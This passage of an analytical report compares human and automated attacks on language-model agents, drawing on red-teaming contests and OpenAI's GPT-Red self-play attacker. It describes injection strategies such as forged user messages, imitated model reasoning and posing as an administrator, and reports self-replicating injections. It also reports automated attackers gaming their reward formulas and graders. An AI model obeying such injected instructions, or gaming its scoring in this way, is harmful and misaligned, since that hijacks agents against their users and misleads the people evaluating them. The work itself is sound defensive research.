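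Maillart and colleagues concluded that people find the bugs that suit their skills and then do better in another programme. They advised companies to put more effort into recruiting new people than into keeping successful ones. This advice may overstate the value of newcomers, since popular companies attract more people and may have more software to search. People may also leave a programme because a new one has opened, not because they have run out of ideas.

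The rules explain at least part of the contrast with the agent contests. A software company normally pays for a bug once and then fixes it, so the finder has to look for another. In the agent contests, a person could break one model and then try the same text on the next.

### New weaknesses or old attacks

Successes could have grown steadily because the models had so many weaknesses that people kept finding new ones, or because people found a few good attacks and kept reusing them. The total number of successes is consistent with either explanation, but it sets an upper limit on how many were the first of their kind.

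The late 2025 contest had 13 models and 41 scenarios, so at most 533 of its 8,648 successes, or 6%, could have been the first to break a given model in a given scenario. The spring contest had 22 models and 44 scenarios, so the limit was 968, or less than 2% of the successes. Every other success broke a model that somebody had already broken in the same scenario, though perhaps in a different way.

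Some attacks were clearly versions of one another. In a sample of 2,679 successful attacks from the late 2025 contest, 63 used nearly the same template, which included the claim that the agent was inside a simulation. One person wrote all 63, which together worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Successes against two of the models rose sharply when people discovered templates that worked widely.

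However, the five main families of such templates made up only 117 of the 2,679 attacks, or about 4%. This understates copying, because the researchers had removed duplicates before drawing the sample, but most of the sampled attacks were not simple copies. The researchers sorted all the attempts into 27 broad strategies, such as forging a message from the user or imitating the model's own reasoning, and an average attempt combined four of them. The many wordings that worked therefore seem to have relied on far fewer ideas.

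Tensor Trust offers better evidence about copying because its records show which attacks each player had received. In *What Victims Take Away*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) traced the origin of 300,092 attacks, excluding short texts and those that contained the victim's access code.

| Where the attacker's text came from | Share of attacks | Share of successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another player had used it on the attacker | 8.9% | 23.2% | 16.4% |
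| Another player had used a similar text on the attacker | 10.7% | 14.8% | 8.7% |
| Others had used it earlier, but not on the attacker | 5.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| The attacker was the first to use it | 74.5% | 48.1% | 4.1% |

Copied texts were four times as likely to succeed as new ones, but new texts accounted for almost half of the successes. A text counted as new even if the player had only changed a few words of their own earlier attack, and the last row also includes every later use of that text by the same player.

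Players mostly copied attacks that had worked. Within a week of receiving an attack that broke into their account, they used the same text on someone else 10% of the time, compared with 0.7% for attacks that failed. The rate was 1% for near-misses, in which the model said "access granted" but kept talking, which the game counted as a failure. Near-misses were more useful to the attackers who made them. After 58% of near-misses, the attacker broke into the same account within an hour, almost always with a different text. Attackers could apparently tell from a near-miss that they should keep revising, which they could not have told from an ordinary failure.

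Most of the copying came from players who were already attacking others when they received the text they copied. Of the 3,244 players who attacked others, only six made their first attack with a text they had received.

### Transfer from strong models to weak ones

After the late 2025 contest, researchers tried the 2,679 sampled attacks on all the models. The 44 that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the easier targets, worked on Opus 4.5. CAISI also stresses that attacks transferred in one direction, and the spring contest showed a similar pattern.

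An attacker who can break the best-defended model may therefore be able to break most of the others with little extra work, but practising on an easy model may teach an attacker nothing that works on a hard one. Shared weaknesses in how models follow instructions could explain this. People may also have tried their best attacks on Opus after those attacks had already worked on other models. Some attacks failed even when researchers retried them on the model they had originally beaten.

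### What the prizes reward

HackAPrompt offered $37,500 in prizes and deducted points for every token in a prompt, as Nasr and colleagues later did in their contest. Prompts grew longer midway through the competition, partly because players discovered that padding could leave no room for the extra text a model tended to add after the required phrase. As the deadline approached, players shortened their prompts to gain points, and some of the best teams partly automated the shortening.

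Other contests have rewarded originality. Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the adaptive prompt injection challenge LLMail Inject* (2025) describes a contest with 621 participants and 370,724 submissions. Teams got bonus points for solving a level early or for solving one that few other teams had solved, so a team with an unusual idea had a reason to use it on the hardest levels.

Gray Swan set aside $86,000 of the $171,800 in its spring contest for the people with the most successes, and used speed to break ties. This favours templates that attackers can quickly adapt to many tasks and models. Smaller prizes went to the first person to break a particular combination of task and model. In another contest, Gray Swan accepted an attack only if it worked in several test cases, and only about 7% of submissions passed. That rule rewards reliability, which matters more to a criminal than to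 someone who needs only one success.

Some entrants got the judges to accept attacks that hadn't really made the agent misbehave. In one task, entrants had to make the agent break a rule against speaking French, and one had it repeat "week-end", which is also a French word, 100 times. In another, they had to make the agent knowingly overcharge for insulin, and one convinced it that the insulin was ten times as strong and so worth the price. Entrants could appeal when the judges rejected an attack but had no reason to appeal when the judges wrongly accepted one, so the remaining errors probably inflate the number of successes.

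Anyone could enter Gray Swan's spring contest, and entrants had only black-box access, so they fit that part of the definition of an amateur. But the leading entrants were not casual hobbyists. The top ten won between about $2,600 and $9,300 each and got fast-tracked job interviews at Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute. Gray Swan also advertises its weekly practice series, *Proving Ground*, as a way to win prize money and get hired for security work. A serious amateur may therefore turn professional within a year or so. Four of HackAPrompt's winners became co-authors of the paper about it.

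One entrant told Gray Swan that Claude wrote a successful prompt of 4,225 words. The entrant had the idea and judged the result. The "human" success rates from these contests therefore partly measure people using AI.

### Contests in 2026

Gray Swan now holds the indirect-injection contest regularly. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, lists rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. Companies that sponsored the spring 2025 contest received all the attacks, which they could use to train their next models. If sponsors train on the attacks from each round, a template that won one contest may fail in the next, just as a popular jailbreak can stop working after a patch.

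Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports a result in which training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection may consist of the same attack repeated. A competition's sponsor may therefore gain more from 100 different attacks than from 10,000 variations on one, but prizes based on the total number of successful attacks encourage entrants to submit variations.

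Gray Swan relaunched its arena in October with $300,000 in prizes for attacks on agents (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). Reflection has joined a three-week public bounty that Gray Swan runs on production agent harnesses, the software that connects models to their tools in real products. Attacks on real products should show more directly what would work outside a contest, though entrants who quickly learn whether an attack worked will still know more about their failures than a criminal would.

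## People and automated attackers on the same targets

Contests like Gray Swan's show how often people succeed, but not whether a program would have done better against the same models. Four studies have compared people with programs. People did much better in 2024 and a program did much better in 2026, although each study gave one side advantages that the other lacked.

### Professional testers against ready-made attacks

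In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) had people try to get four defended language models to comply with 240 harmful requests. Nearly all the testers had tested at least three leading models before those models were released, so they were not amateurs. Each tester had up to 30 minutes per request in an ordinary chat window, and up to three testers could try the same request. Six published automated attacks, including GCG, were run on the same requests.

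| Defence | Requests that people got through | Requests that at least one of the six programs got through |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers, which disrupt the model's internal activations on harmful subjects | 51.7% | 8.3% |
| Latent adversarial training, which hardens the model against disturbances to those activations | 75.4% | 10.0% |
| DeRTa, which trains the model to refuse even partway through an answer | 87.9% | 68.3% |
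| Cygnet, a commercial model from Gray Swan | 70.4% | 0% |

The zero for Cygnet comes from its developers' own tests, which may have used a different set-up. Even so, the programs' results were misleading about which defence was stronger. The programs were less successful against Cygnet than against circuit breakers, but people found Cygnet easier to break.

The programs were at a disadvantage because each could send only one message per attack. About 92% of the people's successful jailbreaks took two or more messages, often starting with harmless questions. Li and colleagues left out a similar automated attack that works through conversation, because its code wasn't available. Their results therefore can't show how much of the gap came from human ingenuity and how much from being allowed to reply. One of the people also used another chatbot to write fake scholarly articles to mislead the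 target.

Successful attacks took people an average of 13 to 17 minutes, depending on the defence. If every first attempt had used its full half hour, testing the four models would have taken 480 hours of skilled work. Li and colleagues estimated that the human attacks cost orders of magnitude more than the automated ones, and warned against reading their results as proof that people are better attackers.

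### Twelve defences and 29 shared scenarios

Automated attacks did much better a year later. When Nasr and colleagues attacked circuit breakers with reinforcement learning, they succeeded on 100% of test requests, compared with 8.3% for the six earlier programs combined. Both studies took their requests from HarmBench, a standard collection, though other details may have differed. The earlier programs had run with default settings, while the new one was trained against this defence. It also used the probabilities that the target assigned to words, which a chatbot's users normally can't see. Much of the 2024 gap between people and programs therefore seems to have come from weak programs, not from anything only people could do.

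Most of the other 11 defences did little better. Their developers had generally reported attack success rates near zero, but *adaptive attacks*, which the attacker revises in response to the defence, succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The success rate against MetaSecAlign, a defence for agents, rose from 2% to 96%. PIGuard, a filter that looks for prompt injections, did better, but the evolutionary search still succeeded in 71% of scenarios where PIGuard protected Gemini 2.5 Pro. PIGuard also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed from 74% to 39%.

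Twenty-nine scenarios, each a combination of a task, a defence and a model, allow a direct comparison between people and the evolutionary search. In each scenario, at least one of the contest's more than 500 participants succeeded. The search, with up to 800 queries per scenario, succeeded in 20 of the 29 (69%).

Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75% of them, about two scenarios more than the search, and that difference could easily be chance. The other two did worse than the search.

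Nasr and colleagues noticed no strategy in the automated search's attacks that was completely new to the research literature or the internet. The search tried codes, other languages, fake system messages and similar tricks until some version worked. Counting only the scenarios where it succeeded, it was usually quick, with a median of 13 queries against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro and 110 against GPT-5 Mini with the strongest defence by this measure.

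### Why one run is a poor match for a crowd

A scenario counted as broken if any person broke it, so the people had hundreds of independent starts, while the automated search had one. If the search's early attempts led it towards an unpromising kind of attack, nobody restarted it from a different point.

Restarting the search could have made a large difference or none. If each run had the same 69% chance of breaking any scenario, two runs would break a scenario 1 − 0.31² = 90% of the time, and three runs 97%. But if the search can always break 20 of the scenarios and never the other nine, a hundred runs would still give 69%. The truth is probably somewhere in between, and one run per scenario isn't enough to tell where.

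The search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, so it might have worked better to divide the budget of 800 queries into four to eight shorter runs. Nasr and colleagues similarly say that the method might benefit more from parallel attempts than from longer ones.

The way queries are counted also favours the human attackers. Nasr and colleagues say the best participant needed as few as 50 queries, but their comparison appears to count each person's queries separately. If 200 people each send 50 queries, the target receives 10,000, over 12 times the automated search's limit.

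In other respects the search had the advantage. Participants saw models under code names and didn't know that a defence might be present, whereas the search received a filter's confidence score after each attempt. Participants also had to let the agent finish the user's task while achieving the attacker's goal, but the search only had to achieve the attacker's goal. For the comparison, Nasr and colleagues counted people's attacks as successful if they achieved the attacker's goal, even though participants had been trying to do both.

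Information can matter as much as the number of queries. A defence called MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same action in both runs. Without a description of how MELON worked, the automated search beat it in 76% of scenarios on one model. With one, the search soon produced instructions that applied only in the first run, and its success rate rose to 95%.

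People's effort was too uneven for the contest to measure how well the defences worked. Nasr and colleagues give success rates per attempt for 30 pairings of a defence and a model, with the defence on and off. In 17 of them, attacks succeeded more often with the defence on. This is probably because people had practised on one version before attacking the other, or because different people had attempted each, rather than because the defences helped the attackers.

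### Typing and scripting on one platform

People can also attack models with their own programs. Crucible, a free website from the security company Dreadnode, lets visitors attack language models by typing in a chat window or sending prompts from a script. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analyses 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 Crucible challenges, such as getting a model to reveal a secret. These users resemble forum hobbyists more than Li and colleagues' testers do. Half made 18 attempts or fewer, and 41% never solved a challenge.

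| How a user attacked a challenge | Cases | Share solved |
|---|---|---|
| By hand only | about 6,300 | 47.6% |
| By hand in some sessions and by script in others | 187 | 63.1% |
| By script only | 160 | 76.9% |

A case is one user working on one challenge. Scripts appeared in only 5% of cases, but those cases succeeded more often, and differences in challenge difficulty don't explain the gap. Scripted cases had the higher success rate on 25 of the 30 challenges, though some of those comparisons rest on only one or two scripted cases.

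Much of automated attackers' advantage may be persistence. Scripted sessions averaged 472.5 attempts, and manual sessions averaged eight. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of success, at least one of eight attempts would succeed about 8% of the time, and at least one of 472 about 99% of the time. In one case, a script trying to read a hidden database table failed 613 times before it succeeded. A person would probably have given up on that approach after a few dozen failures.

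When people succeeded by hand, they took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 minutes for scripts. Mulla and colleagues describe manual attacks as 5.2 times faster, but these medians give a ratio of nearly eight. The times run from the first attempt, so they exclude any time spent writing a script beforehand.

The users chose their own methods, which makes both results hard to interpret. Someone who solves a challenge in two minutes has no reason to write a script, so easy successes are mostly manual and make manual attacks look fast. People who write scripts may also be better programmers, or more determined, and might have done well by hand. But some users turned to a script only after failing by hand, which would make scripts look worse than they are.

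Mulla and colleagues also had to guess who was using a script. They automatically counted sessions of more than 1,000 attempts as scripted and sessions of ten or fewer as manual, then used a classifier and two language models for less obvious cases. A script that worked on its fifth attempt would therefore count as manual. Measuring what automation adds would require randomly assigning people to work with or without it.

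### GPT-Red: an attacker trained by self-play

Most of Crucible's scripts ran for one user on one challenge and had no further use. OpenAI has trained an attacker that carries what it learns from one target to the next. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe in *GPT-Red* how the company trained GPT-5.5 to write prompt injections, using about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for one of its recent production models. They call this the largest published training run devoted to safety.

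The training is a form of self-play between GPT-Red and several defending models. Suppose that a defender has to find a company's refund policy, and that GPT-Red's goal is to make it send a password to an outside address. One round goes as follows:

1. The training software chooses the task, the defender, the attacker's goal and one place where GPT-Red may write, such as a single search result.
2. GPT-Red reads the user's latest message and the original search result. It drafts a replacement, tests it on the defender, sees what happened and revises it.
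3. GPT-Red submits its final version. Automatic checks give it no reward if it has broken the rules, for example by changing something that a real attacker couldn't reach.
4. The defender continues its task with the altered search result. GPT-Red earns a reward if the defender sends the password. The defender earns one if it ignores the instruction and still finds the refund policy.
5. Reinforcement learning adjusts both models, and another round begins.

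Rewarding the defender for finishing its task keeps it from avoiding attacks by refusing to do anything. As the defender learns to resist one kind of attack, GPT-Red has to find another. Its attacks began as simple commands to ignore earlier instructions and became more elaborate later in training.

Early versions of GPT-Red tended to settle on a narrow style of attack when they faced a single defender, so OpenAI trained it against many defenders with different weaknesses. In a test with nine defenders, attacks that worked on one often failed on others, which suggests that GPT-Red was adapting to each.

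GPT-Red has a limited number of queries and no access to the defender's internal workings, but it gets more information than a criminal would. In training, it sometimes gets a full record of the defender's actions after a test, and it often gets the probabilities of the words the defender wrote. It may also get ratings from judging models of how well an attempt went.

In one test outside simulation, GPT-Red attacked an AI agent made by Andon Labs that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. The agent sets prices and takes orders over Slack. GPT-Red received a description of the agent and a simulated copy to practise on. It then got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 to sell for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. It did this by posing as a trusted administrator, which a person could think to do without machine learning.

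### GPT-Red against recorded human attacks

Wallace and colleagues compared GPT-Red with people on scenarios from Gray Swan's late 2025 contest, with GPT-5.1 as the target. They replaced the contestant's text in each scenario with a new attack written by a model. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the contestants on average when it had one attempt and could not test it first. It did much better when it could test drafts on the target, and GPT-Red did better still. InternetUA's *OpenAI створила ШІ-хакера для пошуку вразливостей* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's figures, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and people in 13%.

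Wallace and colleagues describe the 13% for people as an average, so it seems to measure how often a typical recorded attack worked. It doesn't show that people could break only 13% of the scenarios. Nasr and colleagues had counted a success whenever any of several hundred people broke a scenario. That method makes people look stronger against the program than averaging their attacks does, so the choice of method could have changed which side appeared to win.

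The recorded attacks were also fixed texts, some of them possibly written for other models. GPT-Red could keep revising its attack until it worked on GPT-5.1, as a contestant facing that model could have done.

### What a fair comparison would fix in advance

| Comparison | People's side | Program's side | Main imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Up to three testers per request | Six attacks with default settings | Only people could hold a conversation |
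| Nasr and colleagues | Anyone out of hundreds | One run of up to 800 queries | The program got no restarts |
| Mulla and colleagues | Users working by hand | Users who wrote scripts | Users chose their own method |
| Wallace and colleagues | Average of recorded attacks | New attacks tested on the target | The recorded attacks could not change |

A fair comparison would set the total number of queries and decide how to divide them before anyone starts. With 8,000 queries per scenario, for example, 40 people could have 200 each and the program could have 40 fresh runs of 200. The results should include how often one person or run succeeds, for companies worried about a lone criminal, and how often at least one of the 40 does, for companies worried about a public forum.

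The same number of queries can take a person and a program different amounts of time and money. At one query a minute, a person needs over three hours to send 200, while a program can run many attempts at once. An organiser could instead give each side the same number of hours or dollars, but would have to decide whether to include preparation. GPT-Red's training was very expensive, though OpenAI can reuse the result on any number of targets. Experienced testers have years of practice, which is not counted in the cost of their work.

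Both sides would also need the same information about the defence, the same feedback after each attempt and the same definition of success. People should be free to use their usual tools, including chatbots, or the experiment will measure a kind of attacker that is becoming rare. Somebody also has to check the successes by hand, because automated attackers are good at earning points without doing what the experimenter wanted.

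### Programs that exploit their own scoring

Nasr and colleagues caught an attacker repeating a string, which exploited a flaw in their reward formula. The formula rewarded the attacker for making the target likely to produce a phrase that the attacker could choose. Language models tend to continue a repeated pattern, so repetition earned a high score. The researchers checked all of their reported attacks by hand to make sure that none depended on tricks like this.

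OpenAI's attackers did something similar in an exercise where the target was told not to use special symbols and a program checked its replies for them. The attacker asked for an answer in Chinese, and the checker counted the Chinese characters as a violation. Wallace and colleagues say their attackers commonly exploited such ambiguous rules. When training attackers to find jailbreaks, OpenAI also had to reject attacks that already contained the forbidden information and only asked the target to translate or rearrange it.

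Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) found the same problem in both attackers and defenders. *Learning to Attack and Defend* reports that attackers trained for longer conversations often began answering the harmful request themselves instead of persuading the target to answer it. The team gave these attempts no reward. It also penalised defenders for replying to English requests in another language, an easy way to confuse the model grading them.

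Contestants exploit judges too, as Gray Swan found with the overpriced insulin. But a contestant usually knows when a win is only technical and may be embarrassed by it. A program in training will repeat the trick thousands of times, so a small flaw in the scoring can dominate its results.

### GPT-5.6 and last year's attacks

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and earlier versions of GPT-Red had contributed to every production model since GPT-5.2. When Wallace and colleagues replayed the human attacks from the late 2025 contest on GPT-5.6, none succeeded. The grader had marked one as a success, but inspection showed that this was a mistake. GPT-Red, which could adapt its attacks to GPT-5.6, succeeded less than 4% of the time in the same scenarios.

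GPT-5.6 also improved on attacks that it hadn't trained on. OpenAI trained it on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. OpenAI also held out whole types of task from training. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each of these tests, and 89% in the best case. The gain was especially large for injections that imitate the target's own reasoning. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of these, and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%.

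The Hacker News (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 failed one-sixth as often on OpenAI's hardest test of direct injections as GPT-5.5, which was four months older. InternetUA puts GPT-5.6's failure rate at 0.05%. If both figures refer to the same test, GPT-5.5 failed about 0.3% of the time, so the latest round of training reduced a weakness that was already small.

A perfect score against old human attacks is only limited evidence that a model will resist new ones. Nasr and colleagues tried a standard, fixed injection on GPT-5 Mini with no added defence, and it never worked. Their evolutionary search then succeeded in 75% of the same scenarios. The contest attacks were more varied than that injection, but contestants had designed them for 2025 models and couldn't revise them when GPT-5.6 refused.

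GPT-Red's own low success rate is better evidence, because GPT-Red could revise its attacks. However, GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's methods. KataGo learned to resist the adversaries it had trained against, but a newly trained adversary still beat it when KataGo searched less. A new attacker, human or automated, might likewise find a weakness in GPT-5.6 that GPT-Red had missed.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that people may still find new scenarios or kinds of attack. It is hard to say what counts as new, though. They considered injections that imitate a model's reasoning an independent discovery by GPT-Red, but another research team found the same attack at about the same time, and contestants in late 2025 had also imitated models' reasoning. Programs can evidently find more than small variations on stealing a password. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross,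 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 that GPT-Red had found injections that spread by themselves. In a simulation, agents that read the text copied it into their own emails and files, where other agents could read it.

### Live people and other trained attackers

Wallace and colleagues don't report the experiment that is still missing, a contest in which people attack a model like GPT-5.6 and can change their approach when it resists. OpenAI did have experts and outside testers look for gaps in GPT-5.6's safeguards, and it continues to reproduce and fix jailbreaks that people report. The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks before the release, but these don't contradict the results for prompt injection, because GPT-Red had trained less on jailbreaks and on attacks that develop over several messages. People had clearly beaten the programs with those same kinds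 of attacks in 2024.

The evidence from earlier models is only indirect. GPT-5.5 had been trained on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors, and Failure First's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026) lists OpenAI's biology bounty on the model as running from 28 April to 27 July. But that bounty covered only jailbreaks of OpenAI's desktop coding app, so even its results would be weak evidence of how well people can hijack an agent.

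*OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has kept GPT-Red in-house, so amateurs can't use it, but they may be able to build smaller attackers. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained theirs from models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and the attacks also worked on models that weren't used in training. They also tried using models whose safety training had been removed, which hobbyists can already download. These models were not automatically good attackers, so a model that will help with an attack may still need training to do it well.

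Training can narrow the range of attacks an automated attacker uses, which is less likely to happen with a crowd of people. As Bullwinkel and colleagues' attackers and defender improved together, the attackers used a narrower range of attacks, and the defender may have learned to resist little else. Two recent techniques for keeping the attacks varied didn't solve the problem. OpenAI seems to have helped GPT-Red by using many defenders at once, but few others have enough computing power to do this.
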